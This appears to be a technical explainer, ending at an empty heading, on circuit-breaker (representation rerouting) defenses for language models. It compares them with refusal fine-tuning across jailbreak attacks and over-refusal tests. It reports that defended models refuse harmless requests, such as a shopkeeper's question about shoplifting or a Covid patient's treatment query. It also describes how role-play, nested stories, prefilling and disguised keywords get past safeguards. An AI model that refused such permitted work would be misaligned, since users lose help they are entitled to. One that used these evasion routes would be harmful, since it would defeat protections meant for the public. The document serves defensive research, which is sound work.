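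The results on Mistral are less favorable to RR. The RMU-style loss converged and had an average ASR of 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for RR, though its MT-Bench score was 7.1 instead of 7.5. RandP also had a slightly lower ASR than RR, at 6.1%. Zou and colleagues report that random targets generally made Mistral more robust but less capable. The cosine loss's advantages are therefore that it trains reliably and balances robustness and capability well, but an engineer who cares more about robustness than conversation quality might reasonably choose another loss.

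"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" also suggests, for future work, sending harmful representations to a meaningful target, such as the refusal direction or the representation of the token that ends a reply. Either could make the model stop cleanly instead of producing nonsense.

### What happens inside the model when the breaker fires

The weights altered by RR process every prompt, with no separate switch. The breaker "fires" when the altered model's representations of a text are far from those the original model would have computed.

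Zou and colleagues observed this by prefilling Llama-3 with the opening words of instructions for a dangerous synthesis and comparing its representations, token by token, with those of the original model. Little changed at layer 5. From layer 10 on, the cosine similarities changed sharply over the prefilled words, before the model had generated anything. This fits the training setup, which applied the rerouting loss only at layers 10 and 20.

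The norms (lengths) of the representations often rose dramatically too, although neither loss directly encourages longer vectors on harmful text. This is plausibly because adding a large vector to the residual stream is one way to change its direction. In the two-dimensional example, adding (40, −30) to (3, 4) gives (43, −26), which is ten times as long as the original vector and has a cosine of only about 0.10 with it. The original vector is still present in the sum but makes up a small part of it. This change lowers the rerouting loss, which depends on direction and not on length.

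The same change probably causes the incoherent output. The layers above layer 20 have no adapters and receive vectors unlike those they learned to process. Later tokens also attend to the damaged representations, which may be why the model doesn't resume its answer.

When the breaker fires depends on the text. On Mistral, it fired during the same prefilled opening. When Zou and colleagues disguised a key word in that opening by putting hyphens between its letters, the breaker fired only after generation had begun. The cosines then fell slightly, and the norms in the later layers rose sharply. Zou and colleagues describe this delayed pattern as common under attack, with the model beginning a harmful answer and switching to meaningless text before it reveals harmful knowledge.

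A role-play answer could delay the breaker further. If a character spends two paragraphs describing a laboratory before explaining a procedure, the breaker should stay inactive during the description and fire when the procedure starts. The user would see a normal story that turns into nonsense. Whether this protects anyone depends on how much of the procedure appears before the nonsense begins, so an engineer should read complete answers and not just check how they end.

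Zou and colleagues propose a probe that detects when the circuit breaker fires, stops generation and displays a message that the request appears harmful. The norm of the representations is easier to monitor than their cosine similarity to the original model's, which requires running that model on the same text. The choice of layer matters, because with one prefilled opening the norms rose clearly at layer 20 but not significantly at layer 10.

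### The breaker set

The loss defines harm only through the examples in the two datasets. Zou and colleagues built the breaker set by giving an uncensored language model some examples and a wide range of categories and having it write short harmful requests with harmful answers. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) describes the released version as 4,994 short requests on 48 topics. If each of the 150 batches contains 16 of them, the model trains on at most 2,400, or less than half the set.

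Zou and colleagues removed training examples that scored above 0.3 on BLEU when compared with the standard HarmBench behaviors. BLEU measures similarity from 0 to 1 based on shared sequences of words. This filter keeps near-copies of the test questions out of training, but it doesn't remove requests on the same subject in different words. A good HarmBench result therefore shows that the breaker handles new wording and new attacks, but not necessarily new kinds of harm.

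Circuit breakers are harder to train in a model that already refuses harmful requests. A harmful request may put Llama-3 in a state that leads to refusal, and the harmful answer that follows in the training data may then fail to produce the states that training is meant to reroute. To bypass refusal, Zou and colleagues added training examples that keep the harmful answer but omit the user's request. This cut the average attack success rate over the six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

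Leaving the request out of the training examples should help against role-play, because the breaker has to respond to features of the answer itself and cannot rely on a blunt question before it. But the examples also have no fictional setup, so they don't teach the model what a harmful answer looks like after a long one.

When an example includes a request, Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as the assistant's to increase robustness. The breaker can then fire on the request, before the answer starts, so it wouldn't have to rely on the harm signal at the start of the answer, which Chowdhury and colleagues found to be weak. If an attacker disguised the request, the breaker would have to fire on the answer instead.

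### The retain set

For both models, the retain set includes UltraChat (a general collection of chats) and XSTest (a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated refusal). XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, which give the model examples near the boundary between what it should reroute and what it should leave alone. An engineer who trains on XSTest can no longer use it as an independent test of over-refusal.

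For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues also added refusals of harmful requests to the training data to preserve the model's existing ability to decline. Leaving them out lowered the average ASR from 2.5% to 0.6% but also lowered the MT-Bench score. The model trained without them may have replaced some ordinary refusals with gibberish, and both count as failed attacks.

The refusals in the retain set may conflict with the breaker set. The same harmful request can appear with a refusal in one set and a harmful answer in the other, and its representations are identical in both because they don't depend on the reply. If the retain loss covers the request, it holds those representations in place while the rerouting loss pushes them away. Applying the retain loss only to the refusal would avoid this, so an engineer should check which tokens the code includes in that loss.

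### Protection across categories of harm

To test how much the breaker set's coverage of harms matters, Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. They then tested every model on every category, averaging the results over the same six attacks.

Each Llama-3 model was most robust to harms like those it was trained on, and its robustness to other harms depended largely on how similar they were to its training category. Training on a broad category, harmful and illegal activities, generalized better than training on a narrow one, cybercrime. On Mistral, protection transferred relatively well between categories, so the effect of category similarity varies by model.

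The failures in *AmpleGCG-Plus* may have the same cause. The suffixes got past the breaker on 10 of 520 AdvBench requests, and the team suspects that the breaker has a limited ability to recognize harmful representations unlike those in its training set. They didn't test this hypothesis by changing the training data.

Both findings are indirect evidence about frame independence. The category study varied the subject of the harmful text and kept its form roughly constant. If a breaker trained on cybercrime protects less well against other crimes, one trained on direct instructions might protect less well against a smuggler's monologue. This inference applies a result about subject to form, and the real effect could be smaller because a monologue about a crime still shares its subject with the direct instructions.

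### Whether the training data contain role-play

Published descriptions of the breaker set suggest that role-play is rare or absent. Zou and colleagues call the requests short, and the recipe for generating them specifies categories of harm but no personas or stories. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) calls both the harmful and harmless items single-turn examples. The retain set probably includes some harmless fiction, since people often ask chat assistants for stories and UltraChat covers a wide range of tasks. None of these descriptions gives a count of personas or fictional scenes in either set, so it is unclear how much role-play the breaker trains on.

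An engineer can estimate how much of a particular copy of the data contains personas or fictional scenarios by reading a random sample. If none of 200 randomly chosen examples contains either, the true share is very likely below about 1.5%. Searching for a few typical phrases is quicker but misses scenes that aren't introduced as fiction. The engineer should count personas, stories and multi-turn conversations separately in each set, because a breaker set without fiction would be risky to combine with a retain set that has plenty of it.

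The breaker may learn a difference between the two sets other than harm. In the multi-turn study, small neural networks learned to tell the sets apart from the representation of a single token in an answer, with 99.7% accuracy on the original Llama-3 and 99.9% on the version with circuit breakers. Tokens were assigned to training and test data at random, so tokens from one answer may have ended up in both, which would make the task easier. Even so, the two sets are evidently very different. Some of the difference is harm, but some could be the style of the uncensored model that wrote the harmful answers, or their format and length. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the networks, or a breaker trained on the same data, would recognize harm in a story.

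### Adding fiction to the breaker and retain sets

The closest evidence on the effect of new data comes from Lu and colleagues, who wanted to protect models against multi-turn attacks. They took harmful conversations generated by ActorAttack, which they describe as using role-play scenarios to draw out harmful content gradually. They used these conversations to attack another model and added the answers that the HarmBench judge scored as harmful to the breaker set. In a further version, they also added harmless but sensitive requests, with helpful answers, to the retain set.

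The results for Llama-3 are below. RedQueen is a multi-turn attack that presents a malicious request as an attempt to prevent harm. OR-Bench and OKTest measure refusals of harmless requests.

| Training data | ActorAttack ASR | RedQueen ASR | OR-Bench refusals | OKTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No circuit breaker | 58.5% | 25.0% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Original single-turn data | 36.5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
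| With answers from multi-turn attacks | 16.5% | 0.5% | 36.0% | 27.7% |
| With sensitive harmless requests as well | 15.0% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 18.0% |

Lu and colleagues added each harmful answer with a single-turn version of the request instead of the conversation that produced it. The conversations derive from the original breaker set, so the new examples probably covered few new subjects. The improvement may therefore come from the form of the answers, which would support adding harmful text in the forms that role-play produces. But more data of any kind might also have helped, since the experiment had no control with an equal number of ordinary harmful answers.

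Adding harmless examples reversed most of the drop in OR-Bench performance that the harmful examples had caused, but this result overstates the recovery because Lu and colleagues drew the harmless examples from the same larger collection as the test. The recovery was smaller on OKTest, whose prompts are hand-written. On Mistral, adding the harmless examples also raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%. Harmless examples can evidently make a breaker miss attacks that resemble those examples.

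These results don't test fiction, but they suggest that harmful in-character text in the breaker set should make the breaker respond to dangerous content when a character delivers it. If the retain set has little fiction, the breaker may also start to respond to characters and dialogue, and the model could produce gibberish when a novelist asks for an ordinary villain. Harmless fiction in the retain set should prevent this, but without harmful fiction in the breaker set, it could keep the breaker from triggering on any fiction, even when the content is harmful. The safest design is probably to add both, with the same personas, scenarios and output instructions in each set so that only the harmfulness of the content differs.

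The rerouting loss normally covers the user's text too, so putting a whole role-play prompt in the breaker set would push away the representations of the persona and scenery along with those of the request. The breaker might then fire on the role-play frame even when the request inside it is harmless. An engineer can avoid this by leaving the frame out of some examples, as Lu and colleagues left out the conversations, and applying the loss only to the request and the harmful answer in the others. The examples that keep the frame help the model learn to respond to a harmful answer in the context where an attacker would produce it.

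Some personas and scenarios should stay out of both sets, so that the engineer can still test the breaker on unfamiliar frames.

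## Testing on persona and fiction attacks, beside refusal fine-tuning

After training a circuit breaker, an engineer needs to know whether the model now answers fewer harmful requests inside role-play, and whether refusal fine-tuning would have worked equally well. Zou and colleagues' 2024 tests mostly address the first question, with good results. Later papers compare the two kinds of training more directly, and circuit breakers do less well in them.

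### Which attacks contain role-play

Zou and colleagues tested RR on plain HarmBench requests and under nine attacks. The attack closest to role-play uses human-written prompts from a research collection of jailbreaks named after DAN. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, also test on this collection, which they describe as 1,405 prompts from 131 communities. Zou and colleagues give one figure for all the human-written prompts, so readers can't separate the effect of personas from that of other tricks.

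Two automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, use a language model to write and revise the prompts. The model can invent characters and stories, but Zou and colleagues don't report how often it did. Chua and colleagues describe PAIR's prompts as paraphrases that resemble educational or safety-related questions, which suggests many contain little fiction. PAIR and TAP are therefore only a rough substitute for a role-play test.

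Prefilling the start of the reply is relevant even though it involves no persona or story, because role-play prompts often include instructions for how the reply should open.

### The 2024 results

The table gives attack success rates from Zou and colleagues for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before and after RR. Mazeika and colleagues trained the R2D2 model against GCG. TAP-T is a version of TAP that reuses prompts developed against another model. The last two attacks in the table require access to the model's internals.

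| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral + RR | Reduction by RR | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR | Reduction by RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 92% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 90% |
| Human-written | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 91% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 66% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 60% |
| TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 80% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
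| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 79% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 82% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 87% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 94% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 95% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 96% |
| Optimized input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 83% | 80.4% | 9.6% | 88% |
| Edited representations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 92% | 91.2% | 8.7% | 90% |

The reduction is the share of the original success rate that RR removed. For PAIR on Mistral, it is 1 − 23.3/69.5, or about 66%.

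PAIR has the smallest relative reduction of any attack on both models. Relative reductions can mislead when the starting rate is low. On Llama-3, RR cut the success rate of human-written attacks to zero, a drop of only 8.3 points, while the 60% reduction for PAIR was 11.2 points. Still, among attacks that need only a chat window, PAIR had the highest success rate against both models with RR.

One possible reason is that PAIR's attacker model reads the target's replies and can abandon an approach that fails, whereas the human-written and TAP-T prompts are fixed. Another is that PAIR rewords the request, which weakened the harm signal in the prompt in Chua and colleagues' measurements. The results can't separate these explanations, which have different implications for role-play. If adaptation is responsible, someone who keeps rewriting a story after each failure should also do much better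 than the fixed prompts did.

The table's best evidence for frame independence comes from the human-written prompts on Mistral. Compared with plain requests, they raised the attack success rate on the original model by almost 20 percentage points, but with RR by only 1.9 points, from 4.9% to 6.8%.

Prefilling the original Llama-3's answer with a generic agreement to the request raised the attack success rate from 12.4% to 84.9%, so its refusals depended heavily on the first few words. With RR, the rate rose only from 1.2% to 3.3%, so the breaker evidently often works even after the attacker has got past the refusal. However, the prompt still stated the request openly, and RR's training covers the user's text as well as the answer. The test therefore doesn't show that the breaker can recognize harm from a character's speech alone. Zou and colleagues also note that openings written for a specific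 request can be more effective than generic ones.

R2D2 did better than RR against GCG, which it was trained to resist, and against translated requests, but much worse against PAIR, TAP-T and prefilling. Yousefpour and colleagues later obtained similar results for R2D2, with success rates of 12.1% for DAN prompts and 47.1% for prefilling. The comparison with RR isn't fully controlled, because R2D2 is a version of a different model, Zephyr 7B, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

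### What the 2024 comparison leaves open

Zou and colleagues added RR to models that already had refusal training. Their "refusal trained" column therefore shows results before any extra training, and the RR column shows results after 150 more steps on thousands of harmful examples. A fairer control would use those 150 steps to train the same model to refuse the same requests. Without that control, the table shows that RR adds protection, but not that it adds more than further refusal training would.

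The human-written prompts were also a weak test of defenses on Llama-3, because they succeeded against the original model less often than plain requests did (8.3% compared with 12.4%). Llama-3's safety training may already have covered well-known jailbreaks of this kind.

The result of 0.0% also needs an upper bound. If an attack has a true success rate $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

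$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero. Zou and colleagues don't report $n$ for the human-written prompts. Yousefpour and colleagues used 240 requests for prefilling and for the attack on input vectors, following the original implementation. With 240 attempts, the bound would be about 1.2%. The true number must be different, however, because Mistral's 6.8% doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 240. With 1,000 attempts, the bound would be 0.3%, though repeated attempts on the same request are not fully independent.

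That bound covers new requests placed in the same prompts. For frame independence, the sample of frames matters more. If an engineer picks 5 frames at random from all those an attacker might use and none gets through, up to 45% of the others could still work. With 20 frames the bound is 14%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. These figures are optimistic because attackers don't choose frames at random.

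Yousefpour and colleagues tested the circuit breakers that Zou and colleagues had released and found that DAN prompts succeeded 0.56% of the time against Llama-3 and 1.56% of the time against Mistral. These rates are consistent with 9 and 25 successes in 1,600 prompts. The original rate of zero was nearly correct, but some human-written prompts do get through.

Puzzlingly, plain HarmBench requests succeeded 13.44% of the time in the same tests, far more often than those inside DAN prompts. Yousefpour and colleagues report this exact figure for both released models, which is a little suspicious, and it is well above the rates that Zou and colleagues found. But the circuit breakers that Yousefpour's team trained showed the same pattern, with success rates of 16.25% for plain requests and 4.69% for DAN prompts on Mistral, and 3.75% and 0.25% on Llama-3.

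These models may react to the jailbreak style as well as to the harmful request. When Yousefpour and colleagues wrote harmless requests in the style of an attack, the original Llama-3 answered 92.0% of them and the released breaker answered only 52.4%. The two models answered harmless questions on XSTest about equally often, but the breaker had trained on that set. A breaker that fires on anything resembling a jailbreak will have a very low ASR on DAN prompts, but it may miss an attack written as an ordinary short story. Detecting this reliance on style requires testing harmless requests in the same frames.

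### Refusal and preference training on similar data

Yousefpour and colleagues trained several defenses on material from the same three datasets. One was Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make harmful answers less likely. Unlike ordinary refusal fine-tuning, NPO doesn't need a preferred refusal for each harmful answer, but both work on output text, so NPO can serve as an approximate control for circuit breakers.

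| Model | Training | DAN prompts, ASR | Prefilling, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | NPO | 0.50% | 8.75% |
| Mistral | Circuit breakers | 4.69% | 5.00% |
| Llama-3 | NPO | 0.38% | 20.42% |
| Llama-3 | Circuit breakers | 0.25% | 7.92% |

On Mistral, NPO resisted DAN prompts better than circuit breakers did. On Llama-3, the difference is probably only two successes in 1,600. Under prefilling, circuit breakers did better on both models, by a large margin on Llama-3. This fits the theory that training on outputs mostly protects the start of a reply, while a circuit breaker can still act later in it. The NPO models also refused many more harmless requests, so their low attack success rates under DAN prompts are less impressive than they look.

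Both defenses were trained on data that included harmful requests in the form of jailbreaks, an advantage that Zou and colleagues' breaker lacked. Yousefpour and colleagues class the DAN prompts as outside the training distribution, but these prompts may have been fairly similar in style to the jailbreaks in the training data.

Yousefpour and colleagues report WildGuardTest results for ordinary refusal fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and circuit breakers. DPO trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. WildGuardTest mixes plain harmful requests with jailbreaks, so it is a weak test of role-play specifically. On Mistral, the attack success rates were 15.5% for refusal fine-tuning, 36.5% for DPO and 16.3% for circuit breakers. On Llama-3, they were 10.2%, 0.7% and 7.9%. DPO was the worst of the three on Mistral and the best on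 Llama-3, so results on a single model are a poor basis for choosing a method.

Chua and colleagues' comparison includes DeepInception, which clearly uses fiction. The probes in He and colleagues' study classified this nested-story attack as safe. Chua and colleagues tested it and PAIR on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with 100 harmful requests for each attack. Lower scores are better.

| Training added | Llama-3.1, PAIR | Llama-3.1, DeepInception | Qwen-2.5, PAIR | Qwen-2.5, DeepInception |
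|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.245 | 0.748 | 0.637 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.047 | 0.090 | 0.157 | 0.090 |
| DPO | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.157 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.117 | 0.052 | 0.515 | 0.647 |

The attack success rates that Chua and colleagues report in this table are average scores, not shares of requests. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for full compliance, and the table shows the average rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies complied fully and the rest refused, or that every reply scored 2, which the judge's instructions reserve for warnings and general information. The numbers are useful for comparing rows of this table but not for comparison with HarmBench results.

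On Llama-3.1, the circuit breaker did well against DeepInception's nested story, with a lower score than refusal fine-tuning and a slightly higher one than DPO. It was the weakest of the three against PAIR. On Qwen-2.5, it was the weakest against both attacks. It lowered the PAIR score by about 31% but gave no protection against DeepInception. Whatever it had learned to recognize was apparently missing from the nested story, or too weak there.

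A badly trained breaker could also explain the Qwen result. Chua and colleagues found that the usual recipe had little effect on Qwen, so they used a larger $\alpha$, more steps and bigger batches, and tried two pairs of layers, but the breaker still only partly worked. An expert might find better settings, but an engineer can't assume that a recipe developed on Llama-3 and Mistral will protect another model.

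The three defenses also used different training data. Refusal fine-tuning used harmful requests from Zou and colleagues' dataset, paired with refusals. DPO used 3,000 pairs of replies from another collection, and the circuit breakers used harmful examples from WildJailbreak, which contains jailbreak prompts. Refusal fine-tuning ran for 4,000 steps, while the Llama breaker ran for 150. Chua and colleagues trained each of these models only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

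Another of their experiments suggests that much of the gap on PAIR comes from how strongly each method was applied. When they added a term to refusal fine-tuning that preserves the model's behavior on harmless prompts, Llama's PAIR score rose from 0.047 to 0.180 and its refusal rate on XSTest fell from 23.9% to 6.5%. The circuit breaker falls between the two versions on both measures, with a PAIR score of 0.117 and a refusal rate of 11.3%. A developer can make refusal fine-tuning look better or worse than circuit breakers by choosing how cautious to make it, so a fair comparison has to keep over-refusal roughly equal.

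None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the type of frame, because DAN prompts, PAIR prompts and nested stories differ in length, wording and directness as well as in their use of fiction. Chowdhury and colleagues separated persona, scenario and output instructions, but they didn't test a circuit breaker. The models in these comparisons also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

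### Scoring replies that collapse into nonsense

A model with circuit breakers may begin a reply by agreeing to help and then produce gibberish, so a judge has to decide whether the attack succeeded. Refusal training mostly avoids this scoring problem.

In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked the released Llama-3 circuit-breaker model by optimizing its input vectors. They tried six settings for each of 41 requests and kept the most harmful result. They scored the same replies with the HarmBench judge and with StrongREJECT, a classifier that grades harmfulness more finely. The attack success rate against the circuit-breaker model was 90.2% according to HarmBench but 29.3% according to StrongREJECT. For the original model, the two rates were much closer, at 100% and 90.2%.

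Simko and colleagues attribute the difference to the HarmBench judge's tendency to classify a reply by its first few tokens, even when the rest is nonsense. If they are right, HarmBench scores make circuit breakers look weaker than they are. The size of this effect probably depends on the attack. Under ordinary GCG, the breaker's attack success rate was 2.9% with one judge and 1.4% with the other, a difference of one success in about 70 attempts.

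The opposite error is also possible, since a reply can contain useful instructions before it breaks down. Zou and colleagues checked the HarmBench judge's decisions by hand, which reduces the risk of both errors. An engineer should do the same for a sample of replies and record incoherent replies separately from refusals. Many tests group the two, which hides whether a model politely declined a request for a play or answered it with a page of repeated words.

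### Testing one frame at a time

A sound test compares three versions of the same model: the original, one with a circuit breaker and one with extra refusal fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version should be trained on the same harmful requests as the breaker, paired with refusals, and the same harmless data. Using frames set aside for tuning, the engineer should adjust both defenses until they fail on about the same share of harmless requests, then keep the settings fixed.

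The test uses harmful requests absent from both defenses' training data, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic and in the same form. Every request appears without a frame and inside each of several unfamiliar frames. The system message and generation settings must stay the same across conditions, or they could cause the difference that the engineer attributes to role-play.

The frames should be as varied as in that check and include real fiction, and each should be tested in several wordings. In Simko and colleagues' tests, the released breaker's HarmBench ASR ranged from 27% to 54% when only the settings of one attack changed, and the phrasing of a story could easily matter as much. Ordinary text as long as a typical frame is a useful control because it shows whether length alone affects the defense.

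Each reply then goes into one of four categories: a refusal, harmful compliance, an incoherent reply, or a coherent answer without harmful help. A reply that gives concrete harmful help before collapsing counts as harmful compliance. For each frame $f$, the engineer calculates the gap

$$g_f = \mathrm{ASR}_f - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{bare}},$$

where "bare" means the same requests without a frame. Frame independence predicts a gap close to zero for every frame, not just on average.

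The invented results below show why this matters. Each row covers 200 harmful requests and their 200 harmless partners.

| Frame | Refusal fine-tuning: harmful compliance | Circuit breaker: harmful compliance | Circuit breaker: incoherent on harmful requests | Circuit breaker: incoherent on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Persona only | 9% | 1% | 55% | 3% |
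| Professional scenario | 11% | 2% | 70% | 4% |
| Letter in a novel | 8% | 2% | 70% | 5% |
| Stage play | 10% | 3% | 80% | 59% |
| Nested story | 12% | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Average of the five frames | 10% | 8% | 62% | 15% |

The circuit breaker has a lower average ASR than refusal fine-tuning, 8% versus 10%. But an attacker who discovers the nested story can use it every time and will succeed on 32% of requests, while the best single frame against refusal fine-tuning succeeds on 12%. The breaker's gap is between −1 and 1 point for the first four frames and 30 points for the nested story. With 200 requests, the margin of error on the 32% is about 6.5 points either way, so chance can't plausibly explain the result. With 20 requests, the margin would be about 20 points, and the engineer would know much less about how serious the problem was.

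The stage play's ASR of 3% is misleading because the breaker also produces nonsense for 59% of the harmless requests in the same play. It is reacting largely to the play and only partly to the harm. Inside the letter, the model is incoherent on 70% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which is much closer to what a circuit breaker should do.

Some attackers will try every frame on the same request, so the engineer should also measure the share of requests that get a harmful answer in at least one frame. The averages don't determine this share. For the circuit breaker, it must be between 32% and 40%, because the other four frames add at most 8 points. For refusal fine-tuning, it could be as low as 12%, if the frames all succeed on the same requests, or as high as 50%, if each succeeds on different ones. In the second case, refusal fine-tuning would be the weaker defense against an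 attacker who tries every frame, even though no single frame succeeds on more than 12% of requests.

When one frame has a large gap, the engineer can look inside the model to see whether the breaker failed to fire. Simko and colleagues developed a suitable measure using 159 harmful requests with their answers, which they altered by translating them or capitalizing letters at random. For each altered text, they measured how far the defense moved its representations from those in the original model, then divided this by the distance it moved those of the unaltered text. A ratio of 1 means that the defense affects both equally, while a ratio near 0 means that the alteration nearly eliminates the defense's effect.

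They kept the lowest ratio for each request, and the average for the released circuit breaker was 0.63 with straight-line distance and 0.49 with cosine distance. So the breaker's effect was considerably weaker on the versions it handled worst, even though the content was the same. Nobody has published these ratios for role-play frames, but the same calculation would work with stories instead of translations. In the invented example, a low ratio for the nested story would mean that the breaker barely responds to harmful text there, and that similar stories belong in the breaker set. A high ratio would point to a different problem, such as the breaker firing only after the model has given the harmful part of its answer.

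## Measuring the cost to capability and to harmless requests

RR changes weights that process every prompt, so it can damage harmless answers as well as harmful ones. Zou and colleagues found little such damage on standard capability tests and a sample of ordinary chats. Other researchers found a lot of it when they tested Zou and colleagues' Llama-3 model on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

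### Capability tests

The table gives the scores that Zou and colleagues report before and after RR. They are percentages, except for MT-Bench, which is graded out of 10.

| Test | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR | Mistral | Mistral + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.6 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 62.0 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
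| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 78.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.7 | 51.7 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 78.6 | 78.5 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| Average of the last six | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

Zou and colleagues describe the loss as less than 1%, which is true of MT-Bench and of the averages. But HellaSwag scores fell by 1.8 points on Llama-3 and 2.2 on Mistral, the largest drop on both models. Small gains on other tests offset the drop in Mistral's average. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible ending for a short description of an everyday situation. Zou and colleagues don't discuss the drop, and it may have nothing to do with harm. But HellaSwag is the closest of the six tests to continuing a story, so the drop is one more reason to check fiction separately.

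Circuit breakers for other uses also had little effect on capability. A Llama-3 model with circuit breakers for AI agents scored 76.0 on a function-calling test, compared with 74.8 before, and a model that reads images lost half a point on MMMU, a test of questions about images. In both cases, the retain set also included harmless examples of the same kind of task.

These tests are unlikely to reveal a breaker that fires when it shouldn't, because exam questions and everyday scenes rarely resemble the breaker set. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows that such tests can miss unnecessary refusals by other defenses, in language models that generate text by diffusion instead of word by word. Two defenses refused fewer than 1% of questions in science, mathematics and programming tests, yet they raised refusals on XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts by 8.34 and 16.11 points.

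### Ordinary chats and prompts that look harmful

To measure over-refusal, Zou and colleagues took 500 English, non-toxic requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama-3 refused 11 of them (2.2%) before RR and 31 (6.2%) after. With samples of this size, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Mistral went from 10 refusals (2.0%) to 17 (3.4%), which could be chance. Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests, and R2D2, the model trained against GCG, refused 10.6%.

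Within days of the circuit-breaker Llama-3's release in 2024, independent researchers tested it on a sample of harmless OR-Bench prompts designed to provoke refusals. The original Llama-3 refused 4% of them, and the circuit-breaker model refused 38.5%. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as declining to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for them.

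The two sides found similar increases in refusals on WildChat, but they disagree about which prompts to use. When the same researchers read through 200 WildChat requests, they found that refusals rose from 5.5% before RR to 9% after, close to the increase in the 2024 paper. Claude 3 Opus refused 20% of the WildChat sample, but many of its refusals concerned copyrighted characters, and some were requests for clarification that the judge had counted as refusals. On OR-Bench it refused only 9%, far less than the circuit-breaker model. The comparison with Claude is therefore poor evidence that RR distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones well.

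Both results can be right. Suppose RR added refusals only on prompts like those in OR-Bench, at the rate found there, which is 34.5 points. To produce the 4-point increase on WildChat, such prompts would have to make up

$$\frac{4.0}{34.5} \approx 12\%$$

of ordinary chats. The real share is probably lower, in which case some of the extra refusals were on requests that don't look harmful at all. In one WildChat case, the breaker refused to name two websites with free e-books, while the original model suggested Project Gutenberg.

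The OR-Bench result is more worrying because the sample came from the benchmark's large set of 80,000 prompts, which models rarely refuse, and not from its hard subset of about 1,000. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) finds that in the representations of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, prompts from the large set lie close to ordinary harmless text, while those from the hard subset lie nearer to harmful text. If Llama-3 is similar, the circuit breaker is making the model refuse prompts that the original model could easily distinguish from harmful ones.

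The researchers suspected that the breaker responds to alarming words rather than to the user's intent. It refused to help a user with breathing trouble from Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law". But it can't be responding to words alone, since it also rejected a veiled question about killing an employer and harmful requests translated into French. One could argue that many OR-Bench prompts are oddly worded and that a developer may not mind if the model refuses them. That is reasonable for a user who asks how to install software without hacking anything, but much less so for the shopkeeper or the Covid patient.

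The dispute also affects how to read the attack results, because a model that refuses more is harder to attack. Some of RR's lower ASR may therefore come from extra caution. The retain set could explain why that caution doesn't show up on WildChat, since its UltraChat data covers ordinary chats, while its XSTest data covers only a small range of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Zou and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. The closest work to a replication is by Lu and colleagues, who included over-refusal when they compared circuit breaking with other defenses, and found shortcomings in how existing methods balance robustness and usability. They trained their own breakers instead of testing the released model, so their work supports the general concern but can't confirm the 38.5% figure. Yousefpour and colleagues did test the released model, and also found a drop: the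 share of harmless, jailbreak-style requests it answered was about 40 percentage points below the original model's. The evidence that RR makes Llama-3 refuse more harmless requests is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the prompts.

Engineers repeating these tests on a current model should use newer prompts. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models refused at most 2.8% of XSTest but between 15.2% and 45.2% of a newer set called FalseReject. The paper also reports the model's own refusals separately from blocks by other software. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Without this breakdown, anyone who adds a breaker to a product with existing filters may blame the breaker for harmless requests that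 the filters blocked.

### Counting incoherent replies

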